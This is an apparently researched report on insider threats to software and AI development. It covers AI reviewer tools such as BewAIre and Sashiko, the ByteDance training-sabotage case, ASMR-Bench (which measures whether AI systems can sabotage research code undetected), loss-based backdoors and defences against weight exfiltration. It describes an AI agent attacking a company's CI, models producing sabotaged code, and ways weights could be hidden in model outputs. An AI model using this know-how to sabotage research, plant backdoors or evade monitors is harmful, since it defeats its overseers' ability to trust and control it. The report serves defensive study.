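None of these attacks came from a developer misusing legitimate access. The closest case was the stolen token, which gave an outsider a trusted account's access. Doutre and colleagues cite insider risk as a reason for checking diffs, but they don't describe BewAIre catching an insider, and they say the system is "not foolproof".

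Datadog also has a commercial interest in these results, because it offers the detector as a preview product, *Malicious PR protection*, to customers who host their code on GitHub. The product covers code injection, theft of secrets, malicious packages and attacks on CI. Disguised vulnerabilities are not on the list, so the 87% should not be applied to them.

### Sashiko and the Linux kernel

Sashiko reads patches from the kernel's mailing lists and looks for bugs, regardless of who wrote them or why. BewAIre isn't designed to find this kind of flaw. According to the Linux Foundation's *Sashiko*, the tool reviews each patch in seven passes. One checks whether the code matches the commit message, while others look for problems like memory errors or mistakes in the order of concurrent operations. Further passes merge duplicate comments, test the remaining ones against the code and write a report.

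Sashiko's developers tested it on the bugs repaired by the latest 1,000 kernel commits with a "Fixes" tag, which names the earlier commit that introduced the bug. Using Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Sashiko found 53.6% of the bugs. Newer models did well on real vulnerabilities in another test and might find more.

The test includes only bugs that human reviewers missed, so they score zero on it however good they are. The Linux Foundation describes Sashiko's result as in some sense better than human reviewers, but it is more useful as a measure of what Sashiko adds to human review. If human reviewers catch half of all bugs and Sashiko catches 53.6% of the rest, together they catch about 77%. The real total may be lower, because the test leaves out bugs that nobody has found yet, and those may be the hardest to catch.

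Sashiko's false alarms are less well measured. The Linux Foundation puts their rate "well within 20% range", based on limited manual checks, and considers most of them debatable. This seems to mean that at least 80% of Sashiko's comments are right (its precision), but it doesn't measure the share of harmless patches that Sashiko flags.

Several kernel maintainers found the reviews noisier than that. Soon after Sashiko launched in March 2026, Lorenzo Stoakes wrote in *Re: Introduce Sashiko* (2026) that the false-positive rate had to come down "a fair bit", though he was also about to fix bugs that Sashiko had found in his own patches. Roman Gushchin, the Google engineer who announced Sashiko, replied that instructions written to avoid false alarms had made it miss real bugs. He wanted to measure false alarms on a set of commits verified to have no faults, but Stoakes doubted that the kernel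 had any such commits.

The dispute grew when Andrew Morton, who maintains the kernel's memory-management code, proposed that authors should have to answer Sashiko's comments. Stoakes and others objected, according to *The role of LLMs in patch review*. Morton cited a hit rate of about 60%, but Stoakes replied that this was the share of reviews that found a real bug, not the share of comments that were correct.

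*What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (2026), an analysis by a Microsoft employee who works on Linux, extracted 466 comments from 204 reviews of memory-management patches. If 60% of those reviews each reported exactly one real bug and the rest reported none, about 26% of the comments were correct. The true share could be much higher, because a review can contain several correct comments, but a tool that finds a real bug in 60% of its reviews could still be wrong in most of its comments.

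The analysis sorted comments by subject but did not check whether they were correct. Around 84% concerned the patch or its effect on existing code. Another 9% concerned older bugs nearby, and these were concentrated in about a fifth of the reviews, where they made up 28% of the text on average. An author who received such a review had to deal with a problem someone else had created. Almost no comments appeared in more than one review.

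Other developers were more positive. pbonzini (2026), in *Everyone insane or what?*, wrote that most of the developers he had talked to found the false-alarm rate acceptable. Sashiko had found six things worth changing in his recent patches. He thought it useful to patch authors who wanted a second opinion before asking a maintainer, but not yet to maintainers.

The project has since moved towards using such tools. Ferreira (2026) reports in *Linus Torvalds rebukes anti-AI stances in the Linux kernel code review process* that Torvalds defended AI tools in July 2026, during an argument that had started over Sashiko. Posch (2026) reports in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* that kernel developers were using AI from Meta for reviews by October.

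### From honest bugs to disguised vulnerabilities

A disguised vulnerability can look exactly like an honest mistake, so the 53.6% of test bugs that Sashiko caught is relevant to insiders too. But those bugs were accidents, located wherever developers happened to make them, and many were probably not vulnerabilities. The rate for flaws that an insider has chosen and placed is probably lower, but nobody has measured by how much. A fair measurement would plant realistic vulnerabilities in kernel patches, with the maintainers' agreement, and mix those patches with ordinary ones.

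A backdoor's code may contain no bug, so testing Sashiko on bugs cannot measure how often it would catch a backdoor. Sashiko does check for undocumented side effects, and that check might expose one.

When a tool often makes false comments, an author can more easily dismiss a correct one. Jia Tan had to explain away the Valgrind errors that the XZ backdoor caused, and users who expect one comment in four to be wrong will accept such an explanation more readily than those who expect one in a hundred. In the discussion below Paf (2026), *False positive identification rate*, one LWN reader warned of another risk, that a convincing but mistaken comment could lead a developer to break working code. Paf replied that in his experience Sashiko was rarely wrong when it expressed certainty.

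### Alerting after a merge or blocking before it

The first version of BewAIre checked pull requests after they were merged, so nobody had to wait for the check, but malicious code could be in the product before anyone read the alert. Whether that matters depends on how soon the code runs. If the online shop releases new software once a week, an alert within minutes leaves days to remove a backdoor. But if it puts each merged change into use immediately, the altered error reporter could send out the secret keys before an engineer opens the alert.

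Datadog itself now argues for checking CI settings before a merge, because an alert comes after the vulnerable settings are in use. By February 2026 BewAIre was also checking pull requests as they were opened. Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper, in *When an AI agent came knocking*, give the times for the hackerbot-claw attack:

| Time (UTC), 27 February 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 5:26:25 | The agent opens a pull request |
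| 5:26:42 | CI runs the agent's command, which fails |
| 5:26:58 | BewAIre raises an alert |
| 5:44:30 | The agent opens another pull request |
| 5:44:45 | CI runs the command again |
| 5:46:45 | The agent adds a harmless commit to a new branch |
| 16:28 | Datadog merges a fix for the weakness in its CI |

BewAIre responded in about half a minute, but the command had already run. Blocking the merge would not have helped either, because CI ran the command before any merge. Restrictions that did not depend on detecting the attack limited the damage. The CI job could not change the main branch or approve a pull request, and it had no access to important secrets. A check can stop this kind of attack only if it finishes before CI runs the new code. Otherwise, CI has to run the code without access to anything valuable.

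A tool that blocks changes needs a low false-alarm rate, because each false alarm holds up somebody's work. Datadog would wrongly hold about three pull requests a week at BewAIre's reported rate, but 800 a week at the 8% measured for PRGuard on security-sensitive changes. Sashiko commented on 252 of the 406 sets of memory-management patches in the Microsoft employee's sample, so blocking every set that drew a comment would stop more than half.

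A team can also hold a flagged change until another trusted person has examined it. For three changes a week, this would take little effort, and it would prevent any malicious code from running during the investigation. Less certain warnings could go to the author as ordinary comments. Gushchin considered a similar arrangement for Sashiko, in which maintainers would receive a copy only when a review raised serious concerns. But because the author may be the attacker, someone else should also see each warning.

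### Who can overrule the check?

A block stops a trusted developer only if that developer cannot get around it. On GitHub, administrators can bypass branch protections by default, and some projects let a developer skip CI for a commit. The higher levels of SLSA's guidelines are meant to limit such bypasses.

At Level 3, the hosting system must enforce the organisation's chosen rules on protected branches and record that it did so. One such rule might require a reviewer model to check every change. If an administrator switches the rule off, the claim that it was continuously in force ends and can begin again only from a later version. Administrators can still override the rule, but doing so leaves a gap in the record that others can see. An organisation could also require a second person to agree to each override, as SLSA already recommends for permanently deleting part of a project's history.

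SLSA Level 4 adds approval by two trusted people. SLSA defines a trusted person as a human, so a reviewer model cannot count as one of the two. If it could, an insider would only need to get a change past the model, and no other person would have to read it.

In *Stop false review statements*, a kernel maintainer objected to a bot that marked patches as "Reviewed-by", arguing that the tag is a statement of opinion and a tool cannot hold one. Another participant replied that no written rule forbade a bot from using the tag.

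Under Level 4, approval must also cover the final version of a change. The two accounts involved must belong to different people, because SLSA's threat list includes an attacker who approves their own change through a second account. Separate accounts do not prove separate people. In the XZ case, for example, fake identities apparently pressed Lasse Collin to share control of the project. Companies can check who is behind an account more easily than open-source projects can, because they know whom they employ.

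SLSA makes an exception for trusted robots, such as programs that update dependencies, which an organisation may allow to merge changes without two approvals. The token stolen in the tj-actions attack belonged to a bot account, and the attacker disguised the commit as the work of another bot. Any exemption should therefore cover only the exact changes the bot is meant to make, and the reviewer model should check those changes like any others.

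SLSA also requires that no one can change a trusted robot's code alone. The same rule makes sense for a reviewer model, its instructions, its list of exclusions and the destination of its alerts. Chen and colleagues treat everything in a pull request as untrusted, including comments, documentation and tests, but they trust the existing repository and the review system. An insider may have written part of that repository and may help run that system. Existing code is therefore weaker evidence when the author of the change also wrote it, and the team that controls the reviewer should not be one whose changes it reviews. Datadog comes close to this, because a security team maintains BewAIre and its alerts go to security engineers instead of the change's author.

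Two-person approval still depends on people who may not read the change closely. SLSA's *Source integrity threats* calls two trusted persons a "proxy" for what the software's producer intends. A model's written objection can make the second person's approval more than a formality, if the system requires that person to answer it before the merge and records the answer.

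## Can review catch sabotage of model-training code?

Someone can sabotage training code without secret access to anything, because the harm is done if the model comes out worse or if an experiment gives a wrong answer that other people rely on. The best-known accusation of this kind concerns an intern at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok.

### The ByteDance case

ByteDance dismissed the intern in August 2024 and confirmed this in October, after rumours had spread on Chinese social media. Rogelberg (2024) reports in *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’* that the company accused him of interfering with model training in its commercial technology team. ByteDance denied any effect on its online business, commercial projects or large models. The rumours were that the incident involved more than 8,000 GPUs, the chips used for training, and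 caused losses of $10 million or more. ByteDance called these claims "seriously exaggerated", yet Rogelberg's headline puts the damage at $10 million.

In November, ByteDance said in an internal notice that the intern had tampered with a research project's code because he was unhappy with how the team allocated resources, according to South China Morning Post's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1 million in damages*. TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024) dates the tampering to June and July. ByteDance sued him for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) and a public apology. Reuters reporters Mo and Goh described the target as infrastructure for training large language models, but the projects former colleagues later named generated images and video.

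The first court found a breach of contract and awarded ByteDance 500,000 yuan, about $70,000. It rejected ByteDance's larger claim and its demand for an apology, according to 凤凰网科技's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026). ByteDance appealed, and the appeal was still pending in mid-October 2026. Reports differ on whether the intern also lost his wages. He says the award roughly equals three years' pay plus some legal costs. Bloomberg, which read the ruling, lists the loss of all his wages as a separate penalty, according to 凤凰网科技's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026).

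In a podcast released in October 2026, the intern admitted to stopping or stalling another intern's jobs about five times in ten days, using a program that GPT had written for him. He said he was responding to that intern, who had been taking over colleagues' computing resources and stopping their programs. He called his own actions wrong but denied touching anyone else's experiments.

Former colleagues give a very different account in a statement naming five of them. 字母榜's *田柯宇“投毒”疑云* (2026), which compares the accounts, reports their claim that the sabotage lasted from March to the end of July and affected two projects. They say he altered parts of PyTorch, a widely used library for training models, on the team's machines. Training of Goku, a video model, at first broke down every day or two, and later could hardly run for three hours. Staff in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle took turns watching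 it around the clock.

No court has ruled on the colleagues' account, and the text of the judgment is not public. In its notice, ByteDance accuses him of altering code over two months, which supports their claim that he did more than stop a few jobs. The notice doesn't support their claim that the sabotage began in March.

If the colleagues are right, reviewing pull requests would have missed much of the sabotage, because the altered library files were on the machines, not in a proposed change. The intern's access was not unusual. 虎嗅's *AI创业，道德有价值吗？* (2026), an opinion column, says that researchers routinely patch libraries to debug large training jobs. It adds that security staff were watching for intruders and leaks, not for colleagues sabotaging each other's experiments.

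The colleagues say they found the cause on 30 July, when someone noticed strange code in PyTorch's data-loading routines on one machine. Login records showed that only the machine's owner and the intern had used it. The intern said he had wanted to study the code. The next day, a colleague found files in his personal directory that seemed designed to disrupt training.

They also say he attended the meetings where the team discussed the faults, so he knew what his colleagues were checking. Jia Tan had a similar advantage with the Valgrind errors in XZ Utils. A team with faults it can't explain should therefore have someone from outside the project examine the machines, without telling everyone who has access.

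Some sabotage involves no code change, so code review cannot catch it. In September 2024 an engineer in Beijing logged in to a server cluster that he was no longer supposed to use and entered a command to delete another department's files. The command ran for more than 17 hours and affected about 89 terabytes of data, including models and training data. He was sentenced to five years and ten months in prison (IT之家, *北京首例“破坏人工智能模型刑事案件”宣判*, 2026). Withdrawing his old account's access would have prevented the sabotage.

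### Why training code is hard to review

Most programs have a known correct output, so a test can catch an error such as an online shop charging the wrong price. A researcher who trains a model often doesn't know what the result should be, because the experiment is meant to find that out. A sabotaged run can finish without an error and produce a believable result.

Three parts of the code matter especially:

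- **Data selection** determines which examples the model learns from. Leaving some out may weaken one ability and leave the rest intact.
- **The loss** is a number that measures how wrong the model's answers are. Training adjusts the weights to reduce it, so a change to the loss changes what the model learns.
- **Evaluation** turns the model's answers into a score. A mistake here can make a good model look bad without affecting the model.

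A reviewer might see a change to any of these as one altered number with a reasonable explanation. Researchers change such numbers all the time, and usually nobody can tell from the diff alone whether the new value is worse.

Running the code helps less than one might expect, because training is noisy. Two honest runs give different scores if they start from different random numbers. Suppose a model's score varies between runs with a standard deviation σ of one point, and a team wants an 80% chance of noticing a drop of d points at the usual 5% significance level. The number of runs it needs with each version of the code is approximately:

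n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² ÷ d²

Confirming a one-point drop takes 16 runs with the old code and 16 with the new, while a three-point drop takes only two of each. Because small drops take more runs to confirm, a team may attribute a real one to chance.

Much of what determines a training result is also outside the reviewed code. Configuration files set the number of training steps and the size of each adjustment, and the data may be on a shared disk. Many runs start from a checkpoint, a saved copy of a model's weights, which a reviewer can't read like a diff. Former colleagues at ByteDance say that one project's early problems came from altered weights in a component that processes text. The problems stopped when a researcher downloaded the component again, but nobody worked out why at the time. Comparing the file's cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of its contents, with the original's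 would have shown that the file had changed.

### An audit of nine research projects

*ASMR-Bench* (2026) measured how well models and people detect sabotage in machine-learning research code. It was meant to test whether AI systems could sabotage the safety research they do without being noticed, but the auditors saw only papers and code, so the results are also relevant to human insiders.

The researchers took nine existing codebases and prepared an honest version of each that reproduced a key finding from its paper, along with one or two sabotaged versions. To count as sabotage, the changes had to reverse or remove the finding, not just shift a number slightly. The general method described in the paper had to stay the same, but the code could depart from it.

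One project studied "subliminal learning", in which a model that likes owls passes this preference to another model through training data made only of numbers. The sabotaged version used different animals and cut the training examples from 10,000 to 1,000. The effect disappeared, so a reader would have concluded that it didn't exist. Both settings would look normal in an honest experiment.

Each auditor received a paper and a codebase that had a 50% chance of being sabotaged, then estimated the probability of sabotage and gave a ranked list of five suggested fixes. The researchers used the probabilities to calculate AUROC, the chance that a random sabotaged codebase gets a higher estimate than a random honest one. The top-1 fix rate is the share of sabotaged codebases for which the first suggestion was right, and the top-5 rate is the share for which any of the five was right.

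| Test | AUROC | Top-1 fix rate | Top-5 fix rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, sabotage by people | 0.77 | 42% | 53% |
| People assisted by models, sabotage by people | 0.68 | 38% | 54% |
| Best model results, sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.80 | 68% | 73% |

Of the three models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, ahead of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Its AUROC of 0.77 is well above chance, but an auditor with that score would be hard to use in practice. If the scores of honest and sabotaged projects followed bell curves of equal width, it would catch about 41% of sabotage at a false-alarm rate of 10%, and only about 10% at a false-alarm rate of 1%. If one project in 100 were sabotaged, the 10% setting would give about 24 false alarms for every sabotaged project caught.

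The human auditors had 15 minutes to read the paper and 105 minutes to review the code. They also received a report from GPT-5.2 and relied heavily on models to understand the code, so their results don't show how well people would do alone. The top-5 rates are nearly equal, and with only nine codebases, a four-point difference in the top-1 rate means little. Part of the gap in AUROC may come from how people used the scale. If a cautious auditor gives projects scores near 40% and a suspicious one gives scores near 80%, pooling their answers can lower AUROC even if each ranks projects well.

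The three models are no longer the newest, and models improved at finding simple bugs while the researchers were building the benchmark. A team reviewing a change to mature code would also have the previous version to compare it with, which these auditors didn't. The benchmark is more realistic for a new experiment, where all the code is new.

### Honest mistakes and missing information

Real research code contains innocent bugs, odd shortcuts and questionable choices. In *ASMR-Bench*, these raised suspicion of honest projects and took up places on the auditors' lists of suggested fixes. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 and the human auditors mostly put the probability of sabotage above 50%, although only half the projects were sabotaged. Claude Opus 4.6 tended to treat oddities as reasonable decisions and mostly gave probabilities below 50%, even when it had suggested the correct fix.

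Finding suspicious code was often easier than telling whether the author had meant it. A research team may find it more useful to ask whether the code affects the conclusion. If the team corrects the code, reruns the experiment and gets the same finding, it can keep the correction without accusing anyone. If the finding changes, the original result was wrong whatever the author intended, and the team has a reason to check who made the code change and when.

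The auditors were much better at finding logical errors than bad choices of data, prompts or settings. Gemini 3.1 Pro's five suggestions included the right fix for nearly every logical error in the code or its mathematics. For four of the bad choices, every auditor's top-5 fix rate was below 20%. The researchers think sabotage is hardest to find when the paper doesn't mention an important choice, because the auditor then has to notice that something is missing.

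One possible low-effort remedy is for a team to require every experiment to list its data, settings and exclusions, with a reason for each, and have a program compare the list with what the code used. Reviewers will then at least see that somebody made a choice, though the list won't show whether it was a bad one.

Sabotage was also difficult to carry out. Most of the researchers' ideas failed at first because a small change often doesn't alter an experiment's overall result. They could keep trying until something worked, and so could an employee with plenty of computing time. However, those trials use shared machines, so investigators could examine them if every run were recorded, including abandoned ones.

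AI agents now write much of the code used to train models, and the results for sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 suggest that AI-written code needs auditing too. Auditors distinguished the model's sabotaged code from honest code about as well as they did human-sabotaged code, but they were better at locating the fault in the model's code.

### Backdoors planted through the loss

A saboteur may want a model to misbehave only when it receives a secret trigger. Attackers usually create such a backdoor by adding poisoned examples to the training data. In *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2021), Eugene Bagdasaryan and Vitaly Shmatikov showed that an attacker could create one just by altering the code that computes the loss. Their attacker couldn't change the stored data, watch the training or see the finished model.

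The altered code made the model learn a hidden task while keeping its accuracy on the official task high. In one demonstration, a model that counted the faces in a photo could also be made to identify particular people. A team that checked its training data and tested the model on ordinary photos would have found nothing wrong.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also showed that such an attack could evade the defences known at the time, most of which examined the data or the finished model. They proposed checking the computation instead. Training software builds a graph of the mathematical operations that lead to the loss, and learning a second task adds operations to it. Comparing the graph with a trusted version can expose the additions. This method suits a standard training routine that seldom changes, but a researcher inventing a new loss has no trusted version to use for comparison.

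### What the finished weights can reveal

Another defence is to inspect the model that the code produced. Reviewers can do this without knowing whether a backdoor came from code, data or configuration. Many existing detectors are classifiers trained on collections of backdoored and clean models, and they don't use information about what the inspected model was supposed to learn.

In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026), a script compares a model's weights before and after finetuning (further training for a particular job) and lists on one page the words whose use the finetuning affects most. A language model reads this page with a short description of the intended change, and decides whether the finetuning did anything else that matters for security.

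The backdoor in the main test made a small code-writing model send web requests to the wrong address when its input contained a trigger phrase. The reviewer flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models (85%) and seven of 320 clean ones (2.2%). It described the backdoor correctly in all 40 cases without access to the trigger.

The method has so far worked only in a narrow range of cases. It found none of 48 backdoors in adapters, which are small sets of weights that many teams add to a model instead of changing the whole model. It also missed all 12 backdoors that changed a single character of the address. Another check, which required less compute, ran both models on six example tasks and listed the words that finetuning had made more likely. With that list, the same reviewer flagged 46 of the 47 models and 41 of the 48 adapters.

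Bulut did not test an attacker who knew the method, and the main model had only 270 million weights. Both checks also need a trusted earlier version, which doesn't exist for a model trained from scratch. Neither check would help much with a sabotaged experiment like the one on subliminal learning, where the conclusion is wrong but the model has no hidden behaviour.

### Rerunning results independently

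A second run can expose sabotage that nobody could see in the code, but only if it doesn't repeat the sabotage. The auditors in *ASMR-Bench* who scored 0.77 were allowed to run experiments, so being able to run the suspect code was not enough. Whether a second run exposes the sabotage depends on which parts of the original run the team replaces.

| What the team reruns | What this could expose | What it would miss |
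|---|---|---|
| The same code on a freshly installed machine | Altered libraries or faulty hardware | Sabotage in the repository, settings or data |
| The same code with data and starting weights fetched again from their source | Altered copies of those files | Sabotage in the code or settings |
| New code that someone else writes from the paper's description | Code that departs from the description, or depends on a choice left out of it | A bad choice that the description includes |

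The first kind takes little effort and would probably have helped at ByteDance if the colleagues' account is correct. The third gives the strongest evidence but may take weeks, so teams should save it for results they will use to decide something important, such as whether a model is safe to release. If the second result differs, the cause may still be an honest mistake in either version, and the two authors have to find it together.

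Nobody will repeat a very large training run just to check it. A team can instead save checkpoints and replay short stretches between them on a clean machine. If sabotage affected a share f of the stretches and the team replays k of them at random, its chance of including at least one affected stretch is:

1 − (1 − f)^k

If sabotage affects 5% of the stretches of a training run, replaying 20 randomly chosen stretches would include an affected one 64% of the time, and replaying 45 would do so 90% of the time. Sabotage that acts throughout the run would be in every stretch, so one replay might be enough. Both estimates assume that the difference between the replay and the original run is larger than the normal variation between machines, and that the team has recorded the order of the data and the random numbers used. If a run stops being repeatable, that alone is worth investigating.

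### Fixed reference runs

A reference run is a small training job that uses fixed data, settings and random numbers and has a result the team already knows. The team runs it after every change to shared code, and regularly on every machine. Fixing the random numbers removes most of the noise, so one run can reveal a shift that would otherwise take 16 runs of each version to confirm.

Running the same job on every machine also shows whether a problem comes from one of them. 虎嗅 reports that Goku's engineers would find 99 machines behaving normally and one that was not, and that restarting that machine made the fault disappear. They took this for the ordinary failures of large training jobs. If the machine's result had differed from the reference, they would have had a reason to compare its files with a clean copy before restarting it.

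A reference run checks only the code it executes. It can miss a fault that appears rarely, or only in jobs that use thousands of GPUs. Honest improvements also change the expected result, and a saboteur could present a harmful change as an improvement. The author of a change should therefore not be able to update the reference values without a second person's approval, and the team should store those values where people who edit the training code can't alter them.

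### Stricter rules for shared libraries

Careful review of every experimental script would slow research a great deal. Most scripts run a few times and affect one result. A shared training library affects every project that uses it, but it changes less often, and its developers can specify and test its behaviour. It makes sense to require two-person approval, a reviewer model and a reference run for the library, and to let researchers edit their own experiments freely.

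Researchers still need to patch libraries while debugging. They can do this in a private copy, as long as any result the team relies on comes from a rerun with the approved version. Shared machines should load that version from a read-only source. A separate system should regularly compare the contents of the installed files with those of the approved files, since a file's date is easy to change.

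The data loader, the standard loss functions and the evaluation code belong with the shared libraries, even if they began as part of someone's experiment. Evaluation code particularly needs protection because a team uses it to judge all its other changes. For each result, the team should record the exact version of the code, libraries, settings, data and starting checkpoint. If the team later discovers that someone tampered with one of these, it can find every result that depended on it.

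## Can review stop code that leaks model weights?

A trusted developer could try to steal a model intact, rather than make it worse, by committing code that leaks its weights. The programs that train and run the model have to read and copy those weights, so a leak can look like ordinary copying.

### Ordinary reasons to move weights

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting AI systems against the most capable states, lists several kinds of work that need direct access to weights, including training, running and finetuning the model and studying its internals. Other programs store the weights and convert them between formats.

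| Program | Why it moves weights | What a leak could resemble |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Saves checkpoints so that a crash does not waste the run | One more place to save checkpoints |
| Storage | Keeps backups and copies them to other data centres | A new backup site |
| Conversion | Rewrites the weights in another format or with fewer bits per number | A working copy that nobody deleted |
| Serving | Loads the weights and sends the model's answers to users | A detailed log or crash report |

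Suppose a developer changes the serving program so that, after a crash, it uploads a snapshot of its memory to a logging service. Engineers often use such snapshots to find bugs, but this one may contain the weights, because the serving program holds them in memory. The diff would look the same whether the developer overlooked this or intended it.

### A data-flow check for weights

Taint analysis, which traces sensitive data through a program, could find that path. A team could set it up in four steps:

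1. Mark the weight files as sources, along with the tensors, the arrays of numbers that a program holds after loading those files.
2. Mark every call that writes to a network, a storage system or a log as a destination.
3. List the approved pairs, such as the training program's tensors and the checkpoint store.
4. Analyse the whole program with each change applied, and block any path between a source and a destination that is not on the list.

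The memory snapshot would fail the fourth step, because nobody has approved sending tensors to the logging service. The check would also catch a commit that saved checkpoints to an unlisted store or printed tensors to a log.

Everything a model produces depends on its weights, so strict tracing would mark every answer as tainted and block the whole service. The team therefore has to define a few exits through which small results may leave, and specify what each may send. The serving program might send text, and the training log might record one loss value per step, but neither could send a tensor. Reviewers would then need to examine any change to an exit closely.

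The check would not detect someone giving an outsider read access to an approved backup store, because the code would still copy weights to the right place. It could also miss a redirected copy if the store's address is in a settings file that the tool does not analyse. And it cannot stop a person with direct access from copying the files by hand. The team can reduce the first two gaps by requiring two people to approve any change to addresses, access permissions or the approved list, and by regularly comparing the approved versions with the settings in use.

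A reviewer model could help with requests to add a pair to the list by judging whether the stated purpose requires the data. For example, an engineer investigating a crash may need the sizes of the tensors but not their values. For a new backup site, the model could look for a recorded decision and check who owns the site. It would need the ownership and access records, which the diff probably won't contain. A person should still have to approve each new pair.

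The US standards agency NIST already has a general control on data flows between designated sources and destinations, and Thiergart and colleagues include it in their draft. But the guidance they add to it is about incoming data, such as poisoned training examples. To keep weights from getting out, they rely mainly on isolation and limits on outgoing data.

### Narrow interfaces to the weights

A data-flow check is easier to build if only a small amount of code can read the weights. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, recommends this in *Securing AI Model Weights*, which draws on interviews with 32 experts. It describes five security levels, and the third is the first meant to stop insiders. At that level, even authorised staff cannot read the weight files directly. They work in one of three ways:

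- They use only functions that the security team has certified as hard to abuse, such as one that accepts text and returns text.
- They run any code they like on a protected server that returns very little data, for example 400 kilobytes an hour.
- They work freely on an isolated network, in a room where nobody may bring in or take out electronic devices.

RAND warns that certifying a function takes more than checking that it doesn't copy the weights. A function that returns a single weight looks harmless in a diff, but someone who can call it repeatedly can collect all the weights. Reviewers therefore have to consider how much a function could reveal over many calls, and the team should limit that total.

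The same applies to limits on individual researchers. RAND suggests a monthly quota of one gigabyte for each approved researcher, with perhaps 50 accounts in all. At that rate, one researcher would need 83 years to take a terabyte. But 50 accounts could take 600 gigabytes a year, far more than the 1% of the weights that RAND gives elsewhere as an example of a yearly total. An attacker would need to control many accounts to exploit this, but a cap on the combined total would remove the risk.

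Thiergart and colleagues propose keeping weights in "Weight Enclaves", isolated systems that run only tested and cryptographically signed code. Nobody could write and run code interactively inside an enclave. Researchers could still experiment quickly with less thoroughly reviewed code, but only outside the enclaves.

This makes the review before signing very important, but the draft says little about how to do it. It requires testing suited to attacks by states and refers to a general NIST control, which lists code review and static analysis as possible methods. The draft's added guidance on that control is mostly about hardware, such as detecting counterfeit parts. The draft does recognise that approved operations that are harmless alone may leak weights in combination, and says that current AI chips have no mechanism to prevent this.

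### Who may change the code

At RAND's third security level, at least two people must approve any update to sensitive code, and nobody should be able to bypass the rule by forcing a change through or editing files directly. Each full copy of the weights requires separate approval, including from a senior executive, so a commit that adds a backup site should not be enough to create the backup.

The fourth level adds a wait of at least 24 hours before a change to the interface code takes effect. RAND adds this because an attacker who controls several employees' computers could otherwise propose and approve a change overnight. The wait could also help against an insider, but only if somebody reads the change during that time.

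RAND also recommends background checks and training staff to report suspicious behaviour. It cites a US Department of Defense report on employees convicted of exfiltration. In almost 40% of those cases, colleagues had noticed something worrying before the arrest, information that would not be available to any code check.

The experts disagreed about how many people should have access to weights. Some thought weights could be secure only if the number fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut was unnecessary or unworkable. RAND's own figures for the third level are up to 100 people with limited output, 50 with access to an isolated network and 20 who can make copies. These figures are judgements, and RAND does not present them as test results.

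### How a limit on outgoing data gives review a second chance

If a leaking commit gets through review, the size of the weights can still help the defender by slowing the copying. Suppose a model's weights take up one terabyte, and hardware limits data leaving the system that holds them to 10 megabytes a second. Copying all the weights would take about 28 hours. Over an unrestricted connection of 1.25 gigabytes a second, it would take about 13 minutes.

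| Time since the leak began | Copied without the cap | Copied with the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 7.5% | 0.06% |
| 10 minutes | 75% | 0.6% |
| 1 hour | All | 3.6% |
| 8 hours | All | 29% |
| 28 hours | All | All |

The cap keeps an alert from coming too late even if an engineer reads it an hour after the merge. The engineer can still stop the program and reread the commit while nearly all the weights are safe. The cap also works if the leak came from a changed setting or a build script that no reviewer saw.

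But a thief may not need the whole terabyte. RAND points out that models still work fairly well with four bits per weight. If the original uses 16, a four-bit copy is 250 gigabytes and would take about seven hours to transfer. Part of a model may also be dangerous by itself. RAND therefore advises assuming that the useful size is at most a tenth of the size in memory, which in this example would take less than three hours to transfer.

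A team can choose its cap by dividing the useful size by the time it needs to respond. Protecting 100 gigabytes for a week would require a cap of about 165 kilobytes a second. Whether the company can accept that cap depends on what other data has to leave. If an answer to a user is five kilobytes, a cap of 10 megabytes a second allows 2,000 answers a second, and a cap of 165 kilobytes a second allows 33.

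RAND's fourth level is much stricter, with a suggested yearly limit of 5% of the size of the weights across all connections. For a one-terabyte model, a protected site could send only one such answer about every three seconds. This may help explain why rate limits caused what RAND calls a "heated debate". Some experts thought the limits were extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they were ineffective and very harmful to that work. Strict limits seem practical for training and research systems but not for a busy public service.

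Thiergart and colleagues avoid the problem partly by designing their network for internal use, with no outside connections. They also suggest processing results inside the enclave so that less data has to leave it. They set their limits on the assumption that a model is much larger than its necessary output, and they accept that a company would need other controls if this were not true.

### Weights hidden in the model's answers

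A public AI service has to send out a great deal of text, and a compromised serving program could hide weights in it. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking the answers. A model chooses each word partly with random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. A separate, trusted server can run the same model with the same seed and measure how plausible each word of the answer is. Runs without tampering differ slightly because of the hardware, but a program that alters words to carry hidden data should cause larger differences.

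On a model with 30 billion weights, their detector cut the data an attacker could hide in the model's answers to less than 0.5% of what the answers could otherwise carry. They estimate that stealing a one-terabyte model would then take more than 200 days instead of about one. The paper gives the false-alarm rate as under 1% in its abstract but as 0.01% later on, and the difference would matter a great deal to a service with millions of users.

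*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) tested how quickly such a check could raise an alarm, using 1,000 series of 250 answers for each model and type of attack. When the attack ignored the seed, the check raised an alarm on every series, typically within the first 15 answers, and on none of the matching honest series. Attacks that accounted for the seed were harder to detect, and the results depended on the model and how fast the data leaked.

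These studies tested answers rather than commits. But a commit that made the serving program hide weights in its answers would change those answers, so the check could expose a leak that reviewers missed. The check works only if the trusted server does not also run the altered code, so a team should not let one commit or one developer change both the serving program and the trusted server's code.

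### Small secrets get no such protection

Under the cap of 10 megabytes a second, a 100-kilobyte source code file could leave in a hundredth of a second. Even at 400 kilobytes an hour, it would take 15 minutes. An encryption key may be 32 bytes long, and if an encrypted backup of the weights is already outside the protected system, the key may be all a thief needs. The data-flow check should therefore treat those keys as sources too.

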